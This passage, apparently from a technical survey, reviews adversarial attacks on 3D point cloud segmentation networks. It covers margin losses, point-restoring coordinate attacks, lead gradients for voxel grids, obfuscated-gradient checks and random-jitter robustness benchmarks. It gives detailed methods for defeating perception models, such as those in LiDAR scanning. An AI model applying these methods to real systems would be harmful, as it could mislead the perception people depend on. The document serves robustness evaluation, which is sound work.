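An attack can instead reduce the probabilities themselves. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, adapts a classifier attack from *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2023). The adapted attack lowers the probability of a chosen class for all the points in that class. If the loss is the sum of these probabilities, its gradient with respect to each point's logit for that class is p(1 − p), which is small when the probability p is near 0 or 1.

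Xu and colleagues use logit margins. For a performance degradation attack, the term for one point is

max(Z_true − Z_other, 0),

where Z_true is the logit of the true class and Z_other is the largest logit among the other classes. The attacker reduces this term until it reaches zero, which happens when another class catches up with the true one. A point that is already wrong contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient.

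| Point | p | Push from cross-entropy | Push from probability | Push from margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Narrowly right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Badly wrong | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

The step rule affects how much of the perturbation is wasted when an attack uses cross-entropy loss. With whole-cloud normalisation, much of the movement goes to points that are already misclassified. With the sign rule, all points move equally far, but a point with both correctly classified and misclassified neighbours may move in the direction that further increases the loss on the misclassified ones.

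The margin loss falls to zero as soon as a point's label changes, so a later move by a neighbouring point can easily change the label back. The loss then becomes positive again and the attack resumes, but if the label changes back on the last step, it stays correct. An attacker can reduce this risk by continuing until an incorrect class leads the correct one by some fixed amount.

The formulas in Xu and colleagues' preprint maximise the margin given above, which would make correct labels more secure. Since the attacks reduce accuracy, the sign in the formulas is presumably a mistake and the attacks minimise the margin.

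For an object hiding attack, the term for one point is

max(Z_other − Z_target, 0),

where Z_target is the logit of the label that the attacker wants and Z_other is the largest of the rest. Suppose a point on a door has logits of 5 for door, 4 for window and 2 for wall. To degrade performance, the attack needs to close a gap of 1, and the easiest result is "window". To hide the door as wall, it needs to close a gap of 3. If door drops below window along the way, window becomes the class to beat.

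Cross-entropy works better for object hiding. The attacker minimises −log of the probability of the target label, and the gradient with respect to the target's logit has magnitude 1 minus that probability. Points that already have the target label with high confidence therefore contribute little to the gradient, and most of it comes from the other points. The choice between cross-entropy and a margin loss matters more for performance degradation.

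Neither loss discourages errors outside the hidden object, because the sum for object hiding covers only the points that the attacker wants to relabel. Moving a bookcase's points also changes the features of nearby chairs and walls. The wall points may well keep their labels, since the attack pushes the features they share with the bookcase towards "wall", but this doesn't help the chair points keep theirs. Xu and colleagues' smoothness penalty doesn't discourage these errors either, because it doesn't depend on labels.

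An attacker could add a second margin term, which Xu and colleagues leave out, to penalise wrong labels outside the object. This would make the attack harder to notice but rule out some of the point movements that hide the object.

### Xu and colleagues' coordinate attack

Xu and colleagues (preprint 2021, published 2023) measure the size of a coordinate perturbation by L0, the number of points moved, so their attacks must choose both which points to move and where. The attacks start with all the points the attacker may move and gradually return the least useful ones to their original positions.

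The bounded attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin loss and move each available point by 0.01 along each axis, using the sign rule.
3. Clip the coordinate changes to the budget ε.
4. Rank the available points by gradient times displacement. Return the 100 lowest to their original positions and exclude them from later rounds.
5. Stop if the attack has succeeded, which for performance degradation on S3DIS means accuracy below 7.6%. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to 50 rounds in total.

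When fewer than 10% of the points remain available, the attack stops restoring points and only moves the ones that are left.

The ranking uses the same approximation as FGSM. If g is the gradient of the quantity the attacker wants to increase, g · r estimates how much that quantity would fall if the point were put back. For the two points in the earlier example, a sign step gives scores of 0.07 and 0.007, so the second point goes back first. A negative score means that the point's displacement now works against the attack, so restoring the point should help.

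In a cloud of 4,096 points, 36 rounds of restoring leave 496 points available, or 12%. Another round would leave 396, which is below the 10% threshold. Xu and colleagues report no count lower than 496, so the attack seems to stop restoring points just before the count would fall below the threshold. It then has at most 14 of its 50 rounds left to compensate for the restored points.

The unbounded attack replaces the sign steps with up to 1,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Its objective combines the number of moved points, the margin loss and the smoothness penalty. The number of moved points has no useful gradient, so once a point and its neighbours are all misclassified, only the smoothness penalty still moves that point. At the paper's reported speeds, a full run takes about 200 seconds at 0.2 seconds per step, compared with 15 seconds for the bounded attack at 0.3 seconds per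 step.

If the unbounded attack makes no progress for ten steps, it adds random noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This range suits colours, which the models scale from 0 to 1. If Xu and colleagues used the same noise directly on ResGCN-28's coordinates, which run from -1 to 1, it would shift points in the positive direction along each axis by an average of 0.5, a quarter of the block's width. That would be enough to destroy most of the progress the attack had made.

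The restoring rule doesn't appear to have worked as intended in the unbounded attack. On ResGCN-28, the attack ended with an average of 4,065 of the 4,096 points moved, although restoring 100 points per round should have cut that to about 500 within 40 rounds. The attack can't have stopped early, since even the lowest accuracy, 8.7%, was above the stopping threshold. The random noise may have displaced points that the attack had already restored. The bounded attack moved fewer points, 2,994 on average.

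The margin loss may also interfere with the ranking. Once a point is misclassified, its own loss term and that term's gradient are zero. Unless the point still affects correctly labelled neighbours, its score is about zero, and the attack ranks it among the least useful points. But returning it to its original position may restore its correct label, and the attack can't move it again. Ranking points by how much accuracy would recover if each were put back would avoid this, but would require many more runs of the model.

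The ranking also scores each point separately, so it can miss points that achieve little on their own but a lot together, for instance because they help determine the same local feature. Tang, Hao and colleagues try to find such groups in their attack on classifiers. They start with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and add points to a group only if the loss curves in a suitable way when the whole group moves. They check this with second derivatives, which measure how moving one point changes the effect of moving another.

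On ModelNet40, the new attack fooled PointNet on every object by moving an average of 34 of 1,024 points. An earlier attack, which also chose points and displacements together, moved 36 points and succeeded on 89% of objects. The gap was much larger on Point Transformer, where the new attack moved 52 points and always succeeded, while the earlier one moved 207 and succeeded on 55%.

The method's theory is less convincing than its results. The paper defines a cooperative group by an inequality and claims that strict convexity guarantees it, but convexity implies the opposite inequality. The selection rule can still make sense, because the attack minimises its loss and the opposite inequality means a lower loss for the combined perturbation. It is also unclear how well the method would work for segmentation. Moving 34 points can change a whole object's single label, but changing thousands of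 separate labels probably requires moving many more. The number of second derivatives also grows with the square of the group's size.

### Recent attacks on segmentation models

Gradient attacks on segmentation models have changed less since then than attacks on classifiers. Chen and colleagues keep the standard rules, typically with cross-entropy as the loss, but apply them to models trained on labelled synthetic scans and then adapted to real scans without labels. The attack uses the true labels of the real scans, which the model never saw in training, to measure the worst case.

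Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation*, change both the step and the loss. They scale the strength of PGD by each point's distance from the viewpoint, so distant points move more. A LiDAR scanner's beams spread out with distance, so a fixed displacement is more noticeable close to the scanner, where the points are dense. With beams 0.2° apart, neighbouring points on a surface facing the scanner are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 17 cm apart at 50 m. A 5 cm displacement would push a point at 10 m past its neighbour but cover less than a third of the gap at 50 m.

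Their loss pushes each point's prediction toward the most likely wrong class, which would be "window" for the door point in the earlier example. Like the margin loss, it favors the easiest error, but it sets a specific target class. Using cross-entropy for that target also keeps the attack from focusing mostly on points that are already misclassified.

Li and colleagues used the attack to corrupt training scans, so their results don't show what it would do to an already trained model. Adapting a model from corrupted rather than clean synthetic scans lowered its mIoU on SemanticKITTI from 32.3% to 15.3%. The results for individual classes only partly support their conclusion that the attack mainly harms common classes, which would make sense for a loss summed over points because common classes contribute the most terms. IoU fell from 68.7% to 35.9% for vegetation, which is common, and only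 from 24.9% to 18.5% for people, who are rare. But it fell from 27.0% to 4.2% for bicyclists, who are also rare.

For sparse voxel networks, Tao and colleagues changed the gradient, using a "lead gradient" that accounts for how moving the points will change which cells are occupied. Other recent changes to the step and the loss come from work on classifiers. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) combines weighted gradients with adaptive step sizes and attacks on random subsets of the points. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets features in a middle layer so that the perturbation is more likely to fool other models.

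## How do neighbour search, sampling and voxel grids interfere with an attack?

Segmentation models use point coordinates in their calculations and also to select which points to compare, which to keep and which grid cells to process. These selections are discrete, so as an attacker moves a point, they may stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. Automatic differentiation treats them as fixed, so the gradient shows how a small movement affects the loss only while the selections stay the same.

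### Neighbour search

A k-nearest-neighbour search returns the k points closest to a centre. The network then uses those points' features and, in many models, their positions relative to the centre. The gradient with respect to these positions is exact as long as the list of neighbours stays the same, but it does not account for points entering or leaving the list. A point just outside the list gets no gradient through it, even if moving the point by a millimetre would bring it in.

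Suppose a centre has two neighbours, A at a distance of 0.10 and B at 0.11, and the model uses only the nearest. The attacker finds that the loss rises as A moves away, so they push A out to 0.12. B is now the nearest point, and A no longer affects this centre. The attacker's gradient was valid only while A was the nearest neighbour, so it stopped applying halfway through the step, when A passed 0.11.

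The effect depends on what the model reads from the neighbour. If it reads only the distance, that distance rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and then stays there. The attacker gets half the expected increase and can do better with smaller steps that move A and B outwards in turn. If the model also reads the neighbour's colour, that input jumps from A's colour to B's at the swap. The gradient at A's old position contains no information about B, so it can't be used to predict the jump at any step size, and the loss might go up or down.

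*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* makes the same distinction. The output of an ordinary image network is continuous, even where max-pooling switches inputs, so smaller steps reduce the error. Smaller steps don't reduce the error where the output jumps, and an attack that lands on the wrong side of the jump may have trouble getting back.

ResGCN-28's dilated search is especially sensitive. Suppose it ranks a centre's 32 nearest points by distance and keeps every second one. If the nearest point moves out past the others, the others each move up one place. The search then keeps the 16 points it used to skip, so all 16 neighbours change although only one point has moved.

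Xu and colleagues measured how much their coordinate attack regrouped points on Area 5 of S3DIS, and found that over 88% of the points in the neighbourhoods changed. This is plausible because the points are close together. If a 1 m wide block of a room contains 5 m² of surface, its 4,096 points are about 3.5 cm apart. One step of 0.01 moves a point 0.5 cm sideways, so after ten steps many points will have passed their neighbours.

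Xu and colleagues argue that this regrouping makes the outcome hard to control and explains why moving points did less damage than recolouring them. The 88% figure doesn't establish this, because new neighbours could cause errors as easily as they could disrupt the attack. Recolouring also causes some regrouping, since the later layers of ResGCN-28 choose neighbours by learned features, which depend on colour. A more direct test would repeat the attack with every point's neighbours fixed to those in the clean scan. If the attack then did much more damage, regrouping would be the likely obstacle.

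### Farthest point sampling and random sampling

Farthest point sampling, which PointNet++ uses to pick its centres, also returns a list of points. The gradient passes through the positions and features of the chosen points, but does not account for how moving a point could change which points are chosen. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so changing one can change later ones.

For example, suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 46, 55, 98 and 100 cm, and farthest point sampling picks three centres, starting from 0. The second centre is the point at 100. The third is the point at 46, which is 46 cm from its nearest centre, while the point at 55 is only 45 cm from its nearest centre. If an attacker moves the point at 98 by 4 cm, to 102, it becomes the second centre. The third is then the point at 55, now 47 cm from its nearest centre, so moving one point has changed two of the three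 centres. On a densely scanned surface the effect is probably milder, because the new centre is usually close to the old one and their groups share many points.

Random sampling, as in RandLA-Net, doesn't depend on coordinates, so moving a point can't change which points the network keeps. The gradient is correct in this respect for any one draw, but it doesn't account for other draws. The next time the network runs, it will keep different points, and a perturbation tailored to the first draw may not work on the second.

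The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this to an image classifier that switched off some of its neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. The attack averaged ten draws at every step, included a fix for a numerical fault, and reduced accuracy to zero.

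Averaging over random draws doesn't help with RandLA-Net's neighbour search, whose results can change abruptly when points move, as in any neighbour search. If the code builds the neighbour lists while loading the data, an attack that edits only the coordinates also leaves the old lists in place. The experiment then tests the network with neighbour lists that don't match the coordinates, which would never happen on a real scan.

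Xu and colleagues left RandLA-Net out of their coordinate attack because its sampling made it harder to locate the points to attack. The model's data preparation randomly duplicates and selects points from the scan, so a point in the room may appear twice in the input or not at all. An attacker who moves only one of two copies has in effect added a point. The study therefore doesn't show whether RandLA-Net would resist the coordinate attack.

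### Voxel grids

The discrete step in voxelisation is rounding. With 2 cm cells, a point that moves from 3.9 cm to 3.99 cm along an axis stays in cell 1, but at 4.01 cm it is in cell 2. The derivative of the cell index is zero everywhere except at cell boundaries, where it doesn't exist.

Some gradient reaches the coordinates if they are also among each point's features. If the features are only colours, as in the networks that Tao and colleagues attacked on ScanNet and S3DIS, the gradient for every coordinate is zero and an ordinary gradient attack can't start.

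The ordinary gradient does not account for the effects of moving points into other cells. Such a move can empty a cell, so that the network no longer computes a convolution there, or fill an empty one. When several points share a cell, the network may take the cell's features from just one of them, and a point that moves in can replace it.

Small budgets can cause many of these changes. If points are evenly spread within 2 cm cells, half of them are within 0.5 cm of a boundary along any one axis, and 87.5% are that close along at least one of the three axes. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 cm can therefore move 87.5% of the points to another cell, compared with about half for 5 cm cells.

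Point Transformer V3 adds another discrete step when it sorts the points and cuts the list into patches. If one point moves from near the start of the list to near the end, every point in between shifts by one place, so each patch boundary along the way moves by one point.

### The lead-gradient attack

Tao and colleagues call the problem with voxel grids "lagged gradient". The attacker computes a gradient for the currently occupied cells, but moving the points changes which cells are occupied, so the gradient is immediately out of date. Their lead-gradient attack estimates how each move would change the occupied cells and includes that effect in the gradient.

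The method starts by writing the output of the convolution at each cell as

output = o × Φ,

where Φ is the ordinary result of the convolution and o is the cell's occupancy, which is 1 if the cell contains a point and 0 if not. This gives the same values as before. The plain gradient treats o as a constant, so the derivative with respect to a coordinate x is

o × ∂Φ/∂x.

The lead gradient also differentiates the occupancy:

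o × ∂Φ/∂x + Φ × ∂o/∂x.

The second term estimates how the output would change if the cell filled up or emptied.

True occupancy is a step function, so its derivative is no more useful than that of rounding. Tao and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. For one point and one cell, let dᵢ be the distance from the point to the cell's centre along axis i, in cell widths. The degree to which the point belongs to the cell is

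r = the product over the three axes of 1 / (1 + exp(λ(dᵢ − 0.5))).

A larger λ makes r change more steeply at the boundary. With λ = 20, 2 cm cells and a point that is central along two of the axes, r along the third axis is almost 1 at the cell's centre, 0.88 at 2 mm inside the boundary, 0.5 on the boundary and 0.12 at 2 mm outside it. The gradient is therefore largest for points that are about to cross the boundary.

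The cell's soft occupancy combines the values for all nearby points:

ô = 1 − the product over the points of (1 − r).

If two points both have r = 0.5, the cell's soft occupancy is 0.75. If a third point is in the middle of the cell, the soft occupancy is almost 1 wherever the other two go, so its gradient with respect to their positions is almost zero. This is the right behaviour, because the third point keeps the cell occupied even if the other two leave.

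An empty cell also needs a value for the attack to account for a point moving into it, so the method adds the empty cells that a point could reach in one step. Each occupied cell has 26 neighbours, but small steps keep the number of added cells manageable. In the later tests in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, the attack needed about 1.7 times as much computation per scan as the plain gradient at a budget of 0.5 cm and about four times as much at 5 cm.

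The coordinates must also affect the network's input features. The attack gives each cell a weighted average of the features of nearby points, with r as the weights, and multiplies it by the soft occupancy. Suppose a cell has a point of brightness 0.2 at its centre, and a point of brightness 0.8 lies 2 mm outside the cell. The weighted average brightness is 0.26. If the outer point moves to the boundary, the average rises to 0.40. The cell's colour therefore depends on where the points are, so even a network that takes only colours as input provides a gradient with respect to the coordinates.

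At the output, the attack reverses this process by dividing each cell's class scores by the soft occupancy, which restores their normal scale, and then averaging them back to the points with the same weights. The loss can then compare each point's prediction with that point's label. A loss computed on cells would be less stable, because a cell's true label can change as points enter or leave it.

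### Results on scenes

Tao and colleagues attacked a Minkowski network on ScanNet and S3DIS, and Cylinder3D on SemanticKITTI. Both are sparse voxel networks, but Cylinder3D's grid is cylindrical and centred on the scanner. They compared the lead gradient, the plain gradient and random perturbations, using the same number of iterations for each. The plain attack also used averaged features on the two indoor datasets, because it would otherwise have had no gradient. The table gives the percentage mIoU after each attack.

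| Dataset and mIoU before attack | L∞ budget | Random | Plain gradient | Lead gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet, 72.22 | 0.5 cm | 71.22 | 60.44 | 25.79 |
| | 1 cm | 70.07 | 55.51 | 11.51 |
| | 2 cm | 57.30 | 38.65 | 5.76 |
| | 5 cm | 15.58 | 8.70 | 3.83 |
| S3DIS Area 5, 66.35 | 0.5 cm | 61.35 | 57.53 | 48.20 |
| | 1 cm | 58.50 | 52.35 | 39.65 |
| | 2 cm | 52.17 | 45.24 | 30.93 |
| | 5 cm | 23.90 | 21.21 | 7.45 |
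| SemanticKITTI, 66.91 | 1 cm | 64.71 | 36.93 | 31.16 |
| | 2 cm | 50.46 | 25.61 | 19.93 |
| | 5 cm | 18.68 | 10.94 | 7.28 |
| | 10 cm | 8.74 | 5.26 | 3.96 |

On ScanNet at 1 cm, random movement lowers the network's mIoU by about 2 points, the plain gradient by 17 and the lead gradient by 61. At 5 cm, random movement alone destroys most of the segmentation, so the choice of attack matters much less.

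The cells are 2 cm wide for ScanNet and 5 cm for S3DIS, which probably explains some of the difference between the two. When the budget equals the cell width, a point can reach any of the 26 surrounding cells, and the lead gradient leaves similar scores, 5.76% and 7.45%.

Some classes held up much better than others. On ScanNet at 1 cm, the lead gradient reduced IoU from 94.8% to 85.6% for floor, but from 83.3% to 10.8% for wall and from 62.1% to zero for refrigerator. On S3DIS at 1 cm, IoU stayed above 86% for ceiling and floor but fell from 51.8% to 11.2% for window. On SemanticKITTI at 2 cm, IoU fell from 97.1% to 75.4% for car and from 94.6% to 8.5% for road. Random movement alone reduced road IoU to 51.6%.

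The lead gradient's advantage on SemanticKITTI is small and may come mostly from tuning. In *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, a later version of the work, new settings reduced the plain gradient's result at 2 cm from 25.61% to 16.01%, while the lead gradient reached 15.17%. The two methods differed by less than one percentage point at every budget from 0.5 to 5 cm.

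Tuning is a less likely explanation for the result on ScanNet. The later version tried eight values of λ from 5 to 40, and even the worst gave 46.14% at 0.5 cm and 20.8% at 1 cm, far below the plain gradient's 60.44% and 55.51%. However, some of the gap may come from the loss, because the plain attack used a loss on cells and the lead attack used a loss on points.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the features. Cylinder3D's features include coordinates, so the plain gradient already flows back to the coordinates well. The results on single objects from ModelNet40 fit this explanation, since that network's features also include coordinates. At a budget of 0.05, about the width of a cell, classification accuracy fell from 92.38% to 79.09% with random movement, 64.06% with the plain gradient and 55.15% with the lead gradient.

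Cell size could also explain the small gap on SemanticKITTI. Cylinder3D's cells are 10 cm deep and 19 cm high, so shifting points by 1 or 2 cm moves fewer of them across a cell boundary, and the occupancy term adds less. Training the same network with and without coordinates as features would separate the two explanations.

### Does a failed attack mean a robust model?

Tao and colleagues attacked the Minkowski network on ScanNet with a budget of 1 cm. The plain gradient left it at 55.51% mIoU, while the lead gradient reduced it to 11.51%. Testing with the plain gradient alone would have made the network look fairly robust.

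Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients, and found it in seven of the nine defences for image classifiers that they examined. One defence, closely related to voxelisation, converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which amounts to rounding down. Its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they ran the network but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation budget. Designers of voxel networks use rounding to save computation rather than to make attacks harder, but it blocks the gradient in the same way.

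The simplest way to check a failed attack is to run it for longer and from several random starts. If the model's score keeps falling, the attack had not finished. More steps do not help when the gradient is zero, but a random start can, because it puts some points in different grid cells and gives them different neighbours.

Another check is to raise the budget. A large enough perturbation should defeat any model, so if the score levels off well above chance, the attack is flawed. Xu and colleagues' results on ResGCN-28 suggest this problem. Their bounded coordinate attack reduced average accuracy to 16.5%, but their unbounded attack, with no fixed budget and up to twenty times as many steps, reduced it only to 27.6%. The smoothness penalty may have limited how far points moved, or the optimiser may have got stuck. Either way, the 27.6% is weak evidence that the model is robust.

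The result of an iterated white-box attack is also suspect if random perturbations, a single gradient step or examples built on another model do better. Athalye and colleagues list these three signs and the two that involve larger budgets, and warn that they may not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still treat the five signs as a sufficient test. The ScanNet results support the objection. The plain gradient did more damage than random movement at every budget, and more as the budget grew, yet it missed most of the weakness at 1 cm.

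A more informative check is to replace the discrete steps with smooth substitutes when computing the gradient. If the attack works better with the substitutes, the plain gradient was blocked. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports this check for image models. Plain PGD always did better than the attack using the substitute, which suggested that nothing was blocking the gradients, but the test used only two images and a very simple substitute.

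When an attack that uses a substitute function fails, the cause may be a poor choice of function. Tao and colleagues also tried bilinear interpolation, in which a point's membership of a cell decreases steadily with distance from the centre. At 0.5 cm on ScanNet, this left an mIoU of 68.08%, a weaker attack than using the plain gradient. With the steeper function described above, the same attack lowered mIoU to 25.79%.

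For neighbour search, a substitute could give every nearby point a weight that shrinks with distance. In the earlier example, weights proportional to exp(−distance/0.01) would give A 73% of the total and B 27%. Moving A to 0.12 would reverse these shares. Both points have a gradient from the start, and the neighbour's colour changes gradually as A moves. Xu and colleagues' attack used no such substitute, so a better attack on ResGCN-28 might do considerably more damage with movements of the same size.

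Gradient-free search avoids the problem because it runs the real network on each candidate and keeps those that succeed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random perturbations within the budget. That covers very little of the space for a scene with 12,288 coordinates, so a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, though a successful perturbation that the gradient attack missed would prove that the attack had overlooked a weakness. A search that moves small groups of points and keeps only the moves that raise the loss should do better than random trials, but it still needs many runs of the network.

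These attacks can fail for different reasons, so Athalye and colleagues recommend running several and counting the most damaging result for each input. For segmentation, that means taking each scan's lowest mIoU across the attacks, then averaging over scans.

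## What does random noise show that a gradient attack does not?

A gradient attack searches for the most damaging way to move the points within a budget, while random noise moves them by the same amount in random directions. Comparing the two shows how much of the damage comes from moving the points at all and how much comes from choosing where they go.

Researchers add noise to point clouds for four purposes. As a control, they move points at random by as much as an attack does, to check that the attack's choices matter. They also use noise to simulate the measurement error of a real scanner, with no attacker involved. Inside a gradient attack, noise provides a random starting position or frees an optimiser that has got stuck, as in Xu and colleagues' unbounded attack. In a gradient-free search, the attacker tries random moves, runs the model on each and keeps the ones that help. Only the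 first two uses measure the effect of noise itself, because in the other two a gradient or a selection rule also shapes the final perturbation.

### Gaussian and uniform jitter

Jitter is an independent random displacement of every coordinate. Gaussian jitter draws each displacement from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Uniform jitter draws it from the range −ε to ε, with every value equally likely.

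Uniform jitter stays within an L∞ budget of ε, while Gaussian jitter has no upper limit. In a cloud of 4,096 points, the largest of the 12,288 coordinate changes is usually about 4σ. Gaussian jitter with σ = 1 cm therefore needs an L∞ budget of about 4 cm, although the average point moves only 1.6 cm.

Uniform jitter is a slightly unfair control for a sign-based attack because its standard deviation is only 0.58ε, while a sign step changes every coordinate by the full ε. Changing each coordinate by +ε or −ε at random is a closer match, since the perturbation is then the same size as the sign step under all four norms.

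Published tests on LiDAR scans use Gaussian jitter with σ from about 1 cm to 20 cm. This is a crude model of laser scanner error. Errors in measured distance move a point along the beam, while jitter is equally likely to move it in any direction. A badly calibrated scanner also shifts many points together, whereas jitter moves each point independently.

### Why random directions do so little

Let g₁ to g_N be the gradients of the loss with respect to the N coordinates. To first order, a sign step raises the loss by

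ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|).

If the signs are random, each term is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the average change is zero. The standard deviation of the change is

ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²).

If the gradient has the same size g at each of the N coordinates, the sign step raises the loss by εNg, while random signs typically raise or lower it by about ε√N × g. The sign step's effect is √N times larger, which is about 111 times for 12,288 coordinates and 548 times for the 300,000 coordinates in a road scan of 100,000 points.

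Unequal gradients reduce this ratio. It is about 88 if the gradients follow a normal distribution, and 10 if only 100 coordinates affect the loss and their gradients are equal. Trying many random perturbations helps little. With equal gradients, the best of 100,000 would raise the loss by about 4.4 standard deviations, which is a 25th of the increase from one sign step.

These figures describe the total loss, and they overstate the difference in the number of wrong labels. A point's label depends mostly on the points around it. If it depends equally on 32 neighbours, or 96 coordinates, the ratio for that label is only about 10. Noise can also add errors without changing the total loss, because it may push one correct label over the boundary while making another more secure.

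The derivation also ignores the curvature of the loss. If the clean scan lies near a low point of the loss, moving its points in almost any direction raises the loss. This increase grows with the square of the displacement, so doubling the jitter roughly quadruples it.

Moving points at random also changes their grid cells and neighbour lists. This probably explains why 5 cm of random movement destroyed most of the segmentation in Tao and colleagues' tests on ScanNet.

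### Jitter in aerial scans

A corruption benchmark is a copy of a clean test set with simulated faults added. Researchers train a model on clean data and test it on the corrupted copy. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one for object classifiers, with 15 kinds of fault at five levels of severity. Six classifiers made about three times as many errors on it as on clean objects. They struggled most with hidden surfaces, rotations and stray background points, and less with jitter.

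In *APCoTTA*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2025) built two benchmarks for segmenting airborne laser scans. ISPRSC covers part of a German town scanned from an aeroplane, and H3DC covers a village scanned from a drone. The team tested KPConv, a network that applies learned weights at fixed positions around each point. The noise changes only the coordinates, not the laser intensity. The table gives KPConv's mIoU at the highest severity, without adaptation to the corrupted scans.

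| Corruption | ISPRSC, mIoU (%) | H3DC, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on all points (σ = 10 cm on ISPRSC, 6 cm on H3DC) | 27.91 | 13.62 |
| Uniform noise on all points (14 cm) | 35.95 | 18.70 |
| Large Gaussian noise on a few points (2 m on 3.5%, 1 m on 1.5%) | 34.98 | 23.18 |
| Impulse noise on some points (11%, 7%) | 48.72 | 21.52 |
| Random deletion of points (30%, 91%) | 49.60 | 50.77 |
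| Deletion of local patches (up to 30%, up to 10%) | 50.02 | 59.69 |

Gao and colleagues list no clean scores beside these, so the deletion results serve as a rough baseline. Gaussian noise lowered mIoU by 22 points more than deleting patches did on ISPRSC, and by 46 points more on H3DC. Deleting 91% of the village's points did far less harm than moving all of them by an average of about 10 cm.

Segmentation degraded more on the village scans than on the town scans, even though the village noise was smaller. This may be because the noise was larger relative to the point spacing. After thinning, the village points are about 20 cm apart, and the average displacement is about half that. The town points are roughly 40 to 50 cm apart, and the average displacement is 16 cm, or about a third of the spacing. The classes may matter too, since in both datasets the model must separate paved surfaces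 from low vegetation, and several centimetres of noise can make a road look as rough as grass.

The two kinds of noise are harder to compare because the paper does not specify whether "14 cm" is the furthest each coordinate can move in either direction or the full width of the range. If it is the furthest each coordinate can move, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 8 cm, which is more than the 6 cm of Gaussian noise on the village, yet it did less harm. If it is the full width, the standard deviation is only 4 cm and the result makes sense.

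The strong sunlight corruption moves a few points a long way. In the village, it moved only 1.5% of the points, but mIoU was 23.18%, compared with 59.69% after deleting patches. Some of the errors may be concentrated in rare classes, which count as much as common ones in mIoU. Even so, a drop this large suggests that the displaced points also changed the predicted labels of points that did not move.

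Much of the damage from jitter comes from the model, not from a loss of information in the scan. Recomputing the averages and spreads that KPConv uses to rescale its features, without changing its weights, raised mIoU under Gaussian noise to 40.05% on ISPRSC and 32.64% on H3DC. The noisy scans therefore still held enough shape information for much better predictions.

### Jitter in road scans

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tests 11 models on road scans. Its "local distortion" adds Gaussian jitter to a random 20% of the points, with σ of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, presumably in metres like the scans. It adds no points and leaves the other 80% unchanged, so it meets the coordinate-only condition.

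Models that turn the scan into an image were relatively robust to local distortion, while models that work directly on points were vulnerable. The image layout may help because moving a point sideways often shifts it by only a pixel or two. In an image 2,048 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.18°, so moving a point 10 cm sideways at a distance of 20 m shifts it by 0.29°, or less than two pixels. The point-based models KPConv and RandLA-Net first thin the scan to a 6 cm grid, so a 10 cm movement can carry a point past its neighbours.

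Voxel models held up well under most corruptions in the benchmark, and cylindrical grids did better than ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that randomly moving points by up to 10 cm ruined Cylinder3D's segmentation. The difference may come from the share of points that move. When 80% of points stay in place, many cells still contain a correctly placed point, but moving every point can disturb every cell.

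Yan and colleagues also found that combining several representations, such as points and voxels, improved scores on clean scans but made models more vulnerable to noise. A model that ranks higher on clean scans may therefore be less robust to jitter.

Their benchmark, SemanticKITTI-C, has the same name as one from a separate project, Robo3D. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests models on the Robo3D version, which has eight corruption types, including fog, snow, wet ground, interference between scanners, missing echoes and a change of scanner, none of which is plain jitter. Its main score averages the errors over all eight types, so a good result on "SemanticKITTI-C" doesn't necessarily mean a model tolerates small random movements of the points.

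### Noise that leaves the points in place

Evidence from indoor scenes is more limited, because some of the best-known noise tests don't move the points. As a random control, Xu and colleagues added noise to the colour channels, with the same L2 size as their unbounded colour attack. On S3DIS, the noise reduced average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for ResGCN-28, 5.4 for PointNet++ and 6.2 for RandLA-Net, while the attack reduced it by 75 to 79 points. On Semantic3D, RandLA-Net's accuracy fell from 98.25% to 79.30% with noise and to 16.00% with the attack.

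Xu and colleagues' experiment supports their conclusion that segmentation models are robust to random noise, but only for colour noise. The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between clouds. With random colour noise, ResGCN-28's accuracy ranged from 7.79% on one S3DIS cloud to 100% on another, although the researchers had selected clouds on which accuracy was above 30%.

*An End-to-End Robust Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Network* (2024) has a similar problem. It adds noise to the models' "normalized inputs", which on ScanNet appear to be colours and surface normals. Point Transformer V3 kept an mIoU of about 77% with noise of size 0.1, but fell to 45.8% at 0.5 and 12.9% at 1.0. These figures probably show how the model handles corrupted features on correctly placed points, and they can't be converted to centimetres of movement.

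The same paper reports a much steeper fall on nuScenes, a set of road scans without colour, where Point Transformer V3 dropped from 80.3% to 63.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and to 1.1% at 0.5. The noise may have changed the coordinates here, but without a scale in metres it is hard to tell how far the points moved.

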